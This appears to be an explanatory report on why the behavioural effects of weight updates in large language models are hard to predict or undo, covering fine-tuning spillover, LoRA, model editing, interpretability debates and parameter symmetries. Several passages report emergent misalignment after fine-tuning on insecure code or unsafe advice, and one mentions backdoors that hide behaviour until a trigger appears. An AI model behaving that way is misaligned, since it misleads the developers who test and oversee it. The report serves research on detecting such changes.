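# Why the effects of weight changes in large language models are hard to predict or invert

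## What it means to predict, read or write a weight change

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights (or parameters), which are numbers, usually billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Developers often change them later to add a skill, correct a fact or alter a manner of speaking, and such a change can also affect behaviour that nobody meant to touch. Researchers have tried to work out what a given weight change does to behaviour, and to find a weight change that produces a behaviour they want, but neither task is routine.

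A small experiment illustrates how hard it is to predict the effects of a weight change. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with about 32 billion weights, and trained it further on 99 short exchanges. Each exchange asked for the model's favourite sports team and gave a team from the American South as the answer. Terry trained a second version on 98 exchanges that named teams from coastal states, then asked both versions and the original nine political questions, to be answered on a scale from 0 to 9. The original rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, while both new versions sometimes gave 1. On ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, the original gave 5 and the new versions often gave 0.

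Terry had guessed that the coastal version would shift towards liberal answers and the southern one towards conservative answers. Instead, the two gave similar answers, and both expressed more support for gun rights and for abortion than the original did. Terry leaves open whether the training mostly taught the model to state opinions, which the original tends to avoid, or partly broke it. One possible sign of damage is that the southern version, when asked to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, sometimes replied along the lines of "Marriage equality is a basic human right".

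Suppose somebody had received only the changed weights, without the training data or a list of political questions. They could have inspected every number, but it would have been hard to tell that the change concerned sports teams, and even harder to tell that it would move answers about immigration enforcement. To see why, one needs to know roughly what the numbers do.

### From tokens to probabilities

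Qwen2.5-32B is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) for each. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The layers are grouped into blocks, typically dozens, and each block has two parts.

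The attention layer moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the comparisons into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix carries the mixture back into the residual stream. The MLP layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the original design, one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, write the whole block in two lines, leaving out a rescaling step:

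h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the block and h″ is the stream as it leaves. After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The matrices are the weights, which are the same for every input, and the vectors that pass through them are the activations, which vary with the input. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the final vector is exactly a sum of contributions, one per layer. The design is harder to analyze than this sum suggests, because each layer computes its contribution from everything the earlier layers have added. Changing a matrix in the fifth block changes what the sixth block receives, and so on to the end, through a nonlinear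 function at every stage.

### What an update is

Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token of some text, and an algorithm, gradient descent, nudges each weight in the direction that makes the correct token slightly more likely. The gradient is the list of those directions: for each weight, how fast the score on the training examples would change if that weight moved a little. Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to an existing model, the base model, with a smaller set of examples. If θ₀ stands for all the weights before and θ₁ for all the weights after, the update is the difference

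Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀ = Σₜ ηₜ gₜ

where gₜ is the gradient at step t and ηₜ the size of that step. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, use this form to define the trace that learning leaves in the weights. Two things follow from it. Each gradient depends on the weights as they stand at that step, so the update reflects the base model and the order of the examples as well as their content. And the gradients come only from the training examples. In Terry's runs nothing in the sum refers to immigration or abortion, so nothing held the answers on those subjects in place.

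An update to a model of this size has as many numbers as the model itself, unless the developer restricts it. The usual restriction is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, and it depends on a fact about matrices. Multiply a column vector b by a row vector a and the result is a full matrix, but a very simple one, of rank one. Applied to an activation vector x, it gives

(ba)x = (a·x) b

In words: measure how far x points along a, and output that much of b. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such pieces and no fewer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original matrix W₀ and trained only an addition of this kind, so that the layer uses

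W = W₀ + ΔW = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with r far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 numbers at each position. A square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers, and a rank-one update to it takes 24,576. Using rank four on two of the four kinds of attention matrix shrank the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

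A rank-one update is about as simple as a weight change can be, but it is still hard to interpret. Its local effect is fully known, since it adds b to the matrix's output in proportion to how strongly the input points along a. But the two vectors alone don't determine which texts produce activations that point along a, or what the later layers do with the added b. Both depend on the rest of the weights. Terry's updates had rank 32 in each matrix they changed, so each matrix had 32 such pairs acting at once.

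Much of the research on weight updates uses LoRA because the files are small, and the results may not carry over to full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that full fine-tuning produces updates with a rank 10 to 100 times greater than typical LoRA settings allow. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different internal structure.

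### Three questions that often run together

The question "Can we tell what fine-tuning will do?" may mean at least three things, and answering one may not answer the others.

One can try to predict behaviour from the training data before training. Terry bet on this approach, and it failed. Others have had partial success without looking at the weights. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, defensible answers about economics with a right-wing or left-wing slant, and the model's answers on criminal justice and the environment shifted in the same direction. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt was enough to reveal the direction of the shift, though it moved the answers much less than fine-tuning did.

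Reading an update means saying how a finished Δθ changes behaviour without testing every input. The training data may not help, because it may be secret, lost or too large to be informative. Chen and colleagues trained a language model to describe updates in plain English. Given 100 tries per update, it produced a correct description for 2% of unseen updates that added a new fact and 16% of those that added a new behaviour.

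Writing an update goes in the opposite direction, from a description of a behaviour to a Δθ that produces it and changes nothing else. Ordinary fine-tuning is good at producing the behaviour, which is why it is widely used. Leaving everything else unchanged is harder, and is also the aim of model editing, which changes a few weights directly to alter one fact or behaviour.

Success at reading does not guarantee success at writing. Barez and colleagues point out that correctly identifying a mechanism inside a model does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour. Writing can also work without reliable reading. The describing model of Chen and colleagues usually fails to name what an update did, but they used its gradients to choose 0.5% of the rows in the original model's weight matrices to remove. After the removal, the original model refused 64.1% of harmful requests, up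 from 57.9%.

To "invert" the effects of a weight change can mean writing in this sense, or it can mean undoing a change already made. Undoing a change is trivial with a saved copy of θ₀, and with a LoRA adapter, subtracting BA recovers the old matrix, as Hu and colleagues note. But both methods remove everything the update did. Terry could restore the old political answers at once this way, but would lose the sports teams. Keeping the teams while restoring the old political answers would require finding a new update.

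Companies meet the same problem in products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT happened to reward metaphors about goblins and gremlins, and how the habit then spread to conversations without that personality. Staff traced it by counting words in outputs and comparing the scores that different outputs had received in training. By the time they found the cause, training of the next model, GPT-5.5, had already begun. As a stopgap for that model in Codex, the company's coding tool, they added an instruction to the prompt rather than locating the habit in the weights and removing it.

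### Why running the model does not settle it

A model's weights almost completely determine its output probabilities for every input, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and see what it does. An obvious objection, then, is that none of this is mysterious. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that most systems choose among the probable tokens partly at random and that rounding in the arithmetic introduces tiny variations, but neither makes it much harder to find out what a model does with a particular prompt.

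There are far too many possible prompts to test a weight change on all of them. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ inputs of just twenty tokens. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these, and they have to choose which. Terry saw a change in political answers because Terry asked political questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, by chance. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that no finite set of tests can fully capture behaviour that appears only in unforeseen circumstances. The clearest example is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

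A useful reading of an update has to do three things that running the model does not. It has to cover inputs nobody has tried. It has to use terms such as "refuses more often" or "flatters the user", since a list of 32 billion weight differences is complete but unhelpful. And it has to take less work than the tests it replaces. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* says that researchers can record every weight and every activation, but that it is very hard to predict from them how the model will respond to new prompts.

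### The claim

This report examines the claim that nobody has found a stable, direct rule that maps weight updates to behavioural properties and holds across models, layers and training runs. "Direct" means that the rule works from the update and the base model, without running the changed model. "Stable" means that a small change in the set-up does not overturn the answer.

Some effects of a weight change can be predicted from others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, the two rates fell close to a single line across models, sizes and training settings. For medicine and home repairs, the line accounted for 97% of the variation.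 But the line predicts one behaviour from another, so someone must run the fine-tuned model on medical questions before predicting how often it will give unsafe advice on home repairs.

Restricting the update to three neighbouring layers brings the same experiments closer to a rule about weights. Updates to the first three layers spread unsafe advice to home repairs more readily than updates to the last three, with slopes of 0.63 and 0.37, and the pattern held for nearly every model and pair of subjects. For sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, the pattern mostly disappeared, and early and late layers gave about the same line. Even when all layers could change, the slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models. A rule of thumb about depth is useful, but it depends on the behaviour and the model.

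Cruder measures, such as the size of the weight change in each layer, are worse predictors of where a model changes most. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compared six pairs of models before and after training for better reasoning. It found essentially no correlation (a median of −0.014) between the size of the weight change in a layer and the shift in the model's internal organisation there. This result concerns internal organisation and not behaviour itself.

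The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model's training history. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model, saved at different points in its original training, on the same insecure code. Some copies became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect switched back and forth from earlier to later copies. A rule based only on the fine-tuning examples would predict the same effect for every copy, so a working rule must also account for the base model, either directly or through the traces it leaves in the update.

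The evidence so far shows only that nobody has found such a rule, not that none exists. Running the model on every input is trivially a rule, but it is doubtful whether there is a short one that takes little compute. There has been some success with very small models. Sharkey and colleagues cite work that proved bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer by analysing its mechanism, though with great difficulty. They list precise editing, predicting behaviour in new situations and predicting what fine-tuning will bring out as open problems. Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, call the gap between explanation and control a set of "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". That forecast may be right, but nobody has proved it either way.

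Recent work on writing weight changes is a reason to keep the claim narrow. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-weight model that diagnosed its own failures, edited the weights behind them without gradients or training, and then did significantly better on problems it had never seen. So a useful update can come from something other than gradient descent. It is still unclear whether a rule can produce one. That depends on how well the same procedure works in a different model and on what else the edits change.

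## Four views on whether weights can be tied to behaviour

Researchers in this debate agree that weights determine behaviour, but disagree about whether a person can work out one from the other without exhaustive testing. They also disagree about what to study: the layers and neurons of the architecture, some finer division of the weights, a large set of labelled weight updates, or the training data. Four positions recur in the literature, and a researcher can hold more than one.

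### Knowing where a model computes something may not help to change it

Much of model editing tries to find where a model computes something and change the weights there. *EngramEdit* (2026) divides this into three stages. The editor locates the internal computation behind a fact, works out what it would have to produce for the model to give the new answer, and changes the weights so that it does. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) call the assumption behind the first stage reasonable but argue that it is false. They conclude that better understanding of a model's mechanisms "may not always translate to insights about how to best change their behavior".

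Their explanation is that causal tracing, the main locating method they examine, shows where information about a fact travels while the model answers, not where a change in the weights would best alter the answer. The two places can differ because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If a fact enters the stream late, an edit to an early layer may still override it, and so may an edit to a later one. Hase and colleagues put this as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they admit that where information enters ought to matter, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers around badly damages a transformer.

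The sceptics also distrust the usual test of where a behaviour is located, which is to edit the suspected place and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit elsewhere might have produced the same change, and that a single success does not show the place to be the best one. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, go further, saying that such a success gives "little to no evidence" that the behaviour is located there. *LACUNA* (2026) adds that researchers have no independent record of which weights hold a given piece of knowledge, so scoring one locating method against another shows only how far the two agree.

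In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue more broadly that any description of an advanced model short enough for a person to work with has to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often lie. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such a description takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, they reason, a far simpler model could probably do the same job. They compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. They still support looking inside models, and favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons.

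This argument is stronger against a short description of a whole model than against a short description of an update. Fine-tuning on 99 exchanges about sports teams might have a simple summary even if the model does not. But the obvious summary of Terry's update, that it made the model favour southern teams, would have left out the political answers. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, call this kind of side effect "fine-tuning spillover". They argue that a model with billions of weights cannot be relied on to absorb a few new examples without altering anything unrelated, even if the weights barely move.

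If the sceptics are right, evidence about where a behaviour is stored in the weights will be a poor guide to where to edit, and side effects will appear where nobody had reason to check. Developers would then have to test behaviour after every change. They could not rely on earlier tests. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues that a model can pass every standard test and still become badly misaligned after one harmless-looking update.

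Few sceptics think that knowledge of mechanisms is useless. Hase and colleagues think it will probably improve editing eventually. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a paper on making models forget things, argues that evidence about location is informative but not enough on its own to decide which weights to change. This position is harder to refute than the claim that location is irrelevant, and it still rules out the simple plan of choosing weights by location alone.

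### The weights are the right object, cut into the wrong parts

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a report from the company Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to the units of analysis. Neurons, attention heads and layers are parts of the model's design, and training need not put one computation in each. A computation may be spread over several heads, and a neuron may take part in several computations. Someone who holds this view could accept everything Hase and colleagues found about layers but still object that it was a mistake to ask which layer holds a fact.

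Bushnaq and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the popular alternative of training a simpler substitute network to imitate a model's activations and then studying the substitute. The substitute has a different form from the original, so understanding how the substitute works isn't enough to identify which of the original weights to change. They want to explain the model in terms of its own weights, partly because this would allow "precise, predictable modifications".

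Their reason for expecting such parts to exist is that a model does not seem to use all its weights on every input. A rank-one piece ba of a matrix, for example, outputs nothing when the activation vector is perpendicular to a, so deleting the piece would make no difference to that input. So one can try to write the full set of weights as a sum

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ

in which each input needs only a few of the terms. Pieces that many inputs need together are candidates for the model's real mechanisms.

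Many uninformative sums also fit that description. Bushnaq and colleagues construct a deliberately absurd one, with a separate piece for every training example, built to give the right output on that example alone, and one last piece to make the total correct. Each example then needs only one piece, but the sum is a lookup table and doesn't explain how the model works. To exclude it, they require that the pieces an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination, not just all at once, without disturbing the output. The lookup table fails because leaving some of the other examples' pieces in place would make the output wrong.

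Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how strict this requirement should be. If it is too loose, explanations of single inputs will not combine into an explanation of the model, and if it is too strict, it can rule out divisions that they would regard as correct. They also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is. Their project depends on models being modular, meaning that distinct parts do different things on different inputs. They take this for granted because otherwise there would be nothing to separate. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject that starting point because they regard the existence of specific processes that a human could grasp as only an assumption.

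On this view, as the parts improve, edits should become more predictable and weight changes easier to read. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest describing each training step as a mixture of strengthening, weakening or modifying known parts and creating new ones. This would turn a list of weight differences into something like a list of changes to mechanisms.

### The link can be learned even if nobody can write it down

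In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose to learn "a general mapping from weight space" to descriptions of behaviour. They define the task as answering a question in ordinary language about how a model M differs from a fine-tuned version M′, given both models.

They argue that it is hard to describe what a given update does, but easy to produce an update that matches a chosen description, by generating examples that fit the description and fine-tuning on them. Doing this thousands of times yields thousands of labelled updates, from which a program can learn to predict the description, without anyone having to understand the mechanism at any stage. Experimenters can also test the program fairly, because they know the correct labels for updates held back from training.

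A second argument is that a fine-tuned model has to use its changed weights to behave differently, so the relevant information must be available to it in some form. Goel and colleagues therefore train an adapter that gets the changed model to describe how it has changed. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, who extended the method in *Introspection Adapters* (2026), think such an adapter draws out an ability the model already has rather than teaching it a new one. If so, a small adapter might work well.

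Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, hold that the weights of a LoRA adapter "already encode what the adapter does", and they try to read them without running the language model. The same update can be stored as infinitely many pairs of matrices B and A, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product BA unchanged. A program that learns from the stored numbers may pick up these arbitrary differences, so Han and colleagues first convert every update to a standard form. *Watch the Weights* (2025) similarly seeks a "weight-based mechanistic understanding" of behaviour and also starts from the weight differences.

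Nobody has yet found the direct rule, and not all of these methods would count as one. Goel and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues attach the reader to the changed model and run the two together. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their reader mainly interprets weights or activations. Han and colleagues work from the weights alone, but their program predicts labels and scores, not answers to open questions.

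The labels are also a problem, because they record what the experimenter meant to train. In such a collection, Terry's southern update would have had the label "prefers teams from the American South", with no mention of guns or abortion. A reader trained on labels like that could score very well and still fail to report side effects.

On this view, readers will improve as they are trained on more, and more varied, labelled updates, until they can handle kinds of update that were not in their training data. If they did, it would show that a usable link between weights and behaviour exists, but it would not provide a formula to inspect. A reader that is usually right could also still be wrong about an important update.

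### The training data and the base model are better guides

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment "a predictable and data-dependent generalization phenomenon". They argue that the effects of harmful training spread most to the prompts that the base model represents most like the training examples. Anyone with the base model and the data can measure that similarity before training starts. Other researchers have explained emergent misalignment by a general direction of misalignment in a model's activations, or by the model taking on an evil persona.

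The mathematics of fine-tuning gives this view some support. The update is a sum of gradients, so the base model, the examples, their order and the training settings determine it, apart from small numerical errors. Anyone interpreting the update is therefore trying to recover information that was easier to read before training.

But Terry also had the data and guessed wrong. Li and colleagues would presumably answer that one has to judge which subjects are related by how the base model represents them, not by how a human reader sees them. That answer is also consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that the same insecure code affected different copies of a model differently, since the copies may represent the same text differently.

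If Li and colleagues are right, rewriting the same harmful content in another format should change how broadly the harmful behaviour generalises, and a misalignment direction taken from one fine-tuned model should often fail on another trained on different data. If fine-tuning instead produces a general persona, the harmful behaviour should appear whether or not a prompt resembles the training examples.

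The claim that data predict behaviour better than the update does goes somewhat beyond what they argue. They compare their method mostly with directions in activations, and not with trained readers of weight differences. They also study only fine-tuning on fixed example answers, and leave reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores for its own answers, to later work. The method cannot help someone who has downloaded a model but cannot see its training data, which is the situation Goel and colleagues and Han and colleagues have in mind.

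### Why a change calls for a comparison

Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make an argument that applies to all four views. An explanation of how a model behaves now, they say, does not explain why its behaviour changed. They start from a measure B of some behaviour and say that a behavioural shift has occurred when

|B(M_post) − B(M_pre)| > ε

where M_pre and M_post are the model before and after an intervention and ε is a threshold that depends on the use. In an example they invent, a medical assistant recommends immediate help in 90% of urgent cases before a change and 20% after it, with the threshold at 50 points. (The change in the example is a new prompt, but the definition covers fine-tuning as well.)

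Suppose an analyst examines only the later model and finds that words such as "mild" and "wait" weigh heavily when it discourages urgent care. The earlier model may have given those words just as much weight. To explain the drop, the analyst has to analyse both models on the same prompts and compare the results, which might show, for instance, that "chest pain" now counts for less. Ciaperoni and colleagues also ask for placebo controls, because any further training changes a model's internals and some of the differences will be unrelated to the behaviour. They want explanations to yield causal predictions that an experiment could refute.

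Developers can test a model before and after a weight change, but Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that tests detect a shift only after it has happened and give little guidance on preventing the next one. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) adds that measuring how often a behaviour occurs does not show whether training removed a mechanism, created one or changed the use of an old one. The difference could matter later, because an unused mechanism that is still present might come back into use.

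Sceptics can accept all this and still doubt that comparative explanations will let anyone predict or prevent harm. Ciaperoni and colleagues expect that they will, but the need for a comparison doesn't prove that they will. The need is also a problem for some existing readers. Goel and colleagues define their task as comparing two models, yet their adapter has access only to the changed one.

### Where the views part

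The disagreements come down to six points that experiments can address.

- Redundancy in the weights is a minor nuisance if a standard form removes it, as Han and colleagues propose, but a serious obstacle if many layers could each hold the same fact.
- Goel and colleagues cite evidence that updates can combine by simple arithmetic, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott describe models as systems of countless nonlinear interactions, in which effects need not add up.
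- *HypoLoop* (2026) treats location as a useful choice, because the same number of changed weights can make different corrections in different places, while Hase and colleagues doubt that locating a fact tells an editor where to change it.
- Bushnaq and colleagues hope that strict enough requirements will single out a model's real mechanisms, but it is unclear whether only one explanation would meet them.
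- Goel and colleagues concede that their reader has trouble with unfamiliar kinds of update, and Shenoy and colleagues argue that larger models and more varied training can largely overcome this.
- Bushnaq and colleagues expect better parts to make edits more predictable, and *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether the parts found so far offer much advantage over untargeted edits.

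## Different weights can produce the same behaviour

Two language models can differ in nearly every weight and still give the same output for every input, so the map from weights to behaviour is many-to-one. Many more settings of the weights qualify if "the same behaviour" means only the same outputs on a test set, or the same rate of refusals. Han and colleagues' standard form for LoRA updates deals with one case of this. Hase and colleagues suspect that many layers could hold the same fact, which is a much harder case.

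### Exact symmetries

A parameter symmetry is a transformation of a network's weights that never changes its output. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, write f_θ for the function that a network computes with weights θ, and count a transformation φ as a symmetry if

f_φ(θ)(x) = f_θ(x) for every input x and all weights θ

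The simplest one reorders hidden units. An MLP layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Each hidden unit owns one row of W₁ and the matching column of W₂. If P is a matrix that shuffles the units, then shuffling the rows and columns together gives

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and an MLP layer in a language model has thousands of units. So there is no reason to expect unit 512 in one model to have the same function as unit 512 in a separately trained model.

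A second symmetry rescales units. ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, satisfies ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the output unchanged. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that this symmetry fails for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. SwiGLU, the design in Llama-style models, keeps a version of it because part of the layer is linear.

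Attention layers have symmetries of their own. Each layer runs several attention computations side by side, called heads, and each head compares queries with keys by taking dot products. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product:

(Rq)·(Rk) = q·k

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) shows how to build the rotation R into the matrices that produce the queries and keys. The values can also be rotated if the output matrix rotates them back. Since the angle can be anything, this gives infinitely many equivalent models. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) gives the general form, in which any invertible matrix can replace the rotation if its inverse cancels it on the other side.

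Recent models have less of this freedom. Many mark word order with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, and most rotations of the weights would interfere with it. Many also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the remaining degrees of freedom. In an older layer with H heads of width D, the function leaves HD² numbers in the query and key matrices undetermined, while in a layer with both newer features and G groups it leaves only GD. For 32 heads of width 128 in 8 groups, the number drops from 524,288 to 1,024. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) lists the symmetries of attention with RoPE and proves that the list is complete. RoPE leaves the value and output matrices largely unaffected,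 and *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses their remaining freedom to make models easier to store at low precision.

The ambiguity in stored LoRA updates, which Han and colleagues remove with a standard form, is a symmetry too. Doubling B and halving A is only one case of it. As *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) notes, the product stays the same for any invertible r × r matrix G:

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

*GPart* (2026) notes that two adapters trained from different random starting values will generally have different B and A, even if they make identical changes to the model. Comparing the products BA instead of the stored matrices avoids this problem.

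Removing every symmetry requires knowing them all, and for some networks the known list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues describe "hidden" symmetries of ReLU networks that do not come from reordering or rescaling. If a = 0, a unit that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x whether b is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one value of b into the other.

### One update, two effects

A network with two weights is enough to show why this matters for updates. Let

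f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁x)

and consider only positive x. With (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3) the network computes 6x, and with (1, 6) it also computes 6x. Now add 1 to w₁. The first network becomes (3, 3) and computes 9x. The second becomes (2, 6) and computes 12x. The two networks had the same behaviour and received the same update, but the update raised the slope by 3 in one and by 6 in the other.

Nobody could have predicted this result from the update and the old behaviour alone. Measuring the size of the update wouldn't have helped, since it is 1 in both cases. But anyone who can see the old weights can predict the result exactly, because the new slope is (w₁ + 1)w₂. So the example rules out any prediction method that uses only Δθ, but not one that also uses the base model's weights.

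To invert the map, someone who wants the network to compute 9x can choose (3, 3), (2, 4.5), (1, 9) or any other pair of positive weights whose product is 9. Finding a pair is easy, but the desired behaviour doesn't determine which one to pick.

The choice of weights can affect later training. In a small step of gradient descent, the gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂ and the gradient for w₂ is proportional to w₁, so the slope changes in proportion to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 13 for the first network and 37 for the second, so with the same example and step size, the second network's slope changes almost three times as much.

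Kim similarly proves that no standard training algorithm with a shared learning rate keeps two equivalent transformers equivalent. In one experiment, Kim paused the training of a model with 123.8 million weights, rescaled pairs of its matrices in opposite directions, and resumed. When training restarted, the model predicted text almost exactly as well as before. By the end, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 3.78 higher than that of a copy that had not been rescaled. Periodically rescaling each pair so that its two matrices were the same size reduced the difference to 0.02 or less.

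Kim imposed that imbalance deliberately, and models seem to have much less of it naturally. In a second paper, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), Kim examined eight public models and found that balancing their attention matrices required scaling them by factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Larger imbalances can still arise in practice, because some compression methods rescale a model's matrices in this way.

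The second paper is also relevant to attempts to find where a model computes something. Researchers often rank parts of a model by the size of their gradients, assuming that a large gradient marks an important part. But rescaling changes the gradients without changing the function, and Kim proves that suitable rescalings can put the attention heads in any order. In a test on a classifier of film reviews, two versions with identical predictions gave different rankings. Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each. The two lists differed in only four heads, but one version then scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing. Balancing the matrices before measuring the gradients fixed the problem in every case Kim tried, as did measuring the effect of removing a head. A ranking by raw gradients is therefore weak evidence about location unless someone has checked it in one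 of these ways.

Comparing activations instead of weights doesn't avoid the difficulty either. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer. They found pairs of networks that computed exactly the same function, although the pattern of which inputs produced similar hidden-layer activations in one was nearly unrelated to the pattern in the other. Under certain conditions, choosing the version with the smallest weights makes this pattern unique. Training does not always end at that version, so the choice provides a standard version to study but guarantees nothing about a particular trained model.

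### Flat regions around trained networks

A symmetry preserves the output for every possible input. If the output only has to stay the same on a particular dataset, far more weight changes are possible. For example, if the two-weight network has w₁ = −1 and the dataset contains only positive numbers, the hidden unit is off for every input in the dataset, so the output is zero whatever w₂ is. Changing w₂ from 6 to 600 has no effect on these outputs, but it changes the output at x = −1 from 6 to 600.

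In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) looked for regions like this in trained networks. They wanted each region to extend in many directions at once and to contain the straight line between any two of its points, with the network's outputs on a dataset staying the same or nearly the same throughout. Most of their networks were small and learned to recognise handwritten digits. They trained the main one, which had three hidden layers of 128 units, on 60,000 images and used 10,000 of those images to look for flat regions.

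Their method starts by splitting the effect of a weight change w into three parts:

ΔF(w) = Jw + P(w) + A(w)

The first part, Jw, is what the gradients predict, with the effects of separate weight changes simply added together. P(w) contains the extra effects that come from changing several layers at once, calculated as if each ReLU unit stayed on or off for each image as before. A(w) is the remainder, which arises because some units do switch. In the two-weight network, suppose w₁ changes by a and w₂ by b, and w₁ stays positive. The slope becomes

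(w₁ + a)(w₂ + b) = w₁w₂ + (aw₂ + bw₁) + ab

The bracket aw₂ + bw₁ belongs to Jw, the product ab belongs to P(w), and A(w) is zero because nothing has switched.

This split helps because the first two parts are much easier to handle than the full network. Lanzillotta and Hofmann find directions in each layer for which both parts are zero on every image. They then check that changes in different layers can be combined without producing an effect that neither has alone. Finally, they measure how far they can move the real network's weights along these directions before switching units alter the outputs by more than a small tolerance. In a network with 64 units per layer, the median distance was about 300 times as long as in generic directions.

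Much of this freedom comes from units that are off for many images. The weights into such a unit can change as long as its output stays the same for the images for which it is on. Familiar symmetries such as rescaling contribute little. In three networks with 64 units per layer, the flat regions accounted for more than 94% of the directions in which a very small step leaves the outputs unchanged, and rescaling accounted for most of the rest. Putting those networks into a standard form that removes rescaling would therefore leave nearly all the redundancy.

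When Lanzillotta and Hofmann doubled the set of images by adding new ones of the same kind, between 93.8% and 99.0% of the flat directions in the hidden layers still had no effect. The rest, up to about 6%, had no effect on the original images but did have one on the larger set. A developer who tests an update on a fixed set of prompts could similarly miss a change that affects other prompts, though nobody has measured how common such changes are in language models.

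They also found that P(w) was larger than A(w) throughout training, which means that most of the nonlinear response to a weight change came from interactions between layers rather than from units switching on or off. An analyst who examines an update one matrix at a time and adds up the results will miss those interactions.

It is unclear how far these results extend to language models, which are both wide and deep. In the second hidden layer, flat directions made up 6.7% of the dimensions in networks with 32 units per layer and 87.9% in networks with 256, which suggests that large models have many of them. But at a width of 128, increasing the number of hidden layers from two to five cut the share in that layer from 79.9% to zero. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found large flat regions in the last layers of two bigger image models, but they could not compute the full extent of those regions, and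 they left attention layers to later work.

### Behaviour that returns while the edit stays

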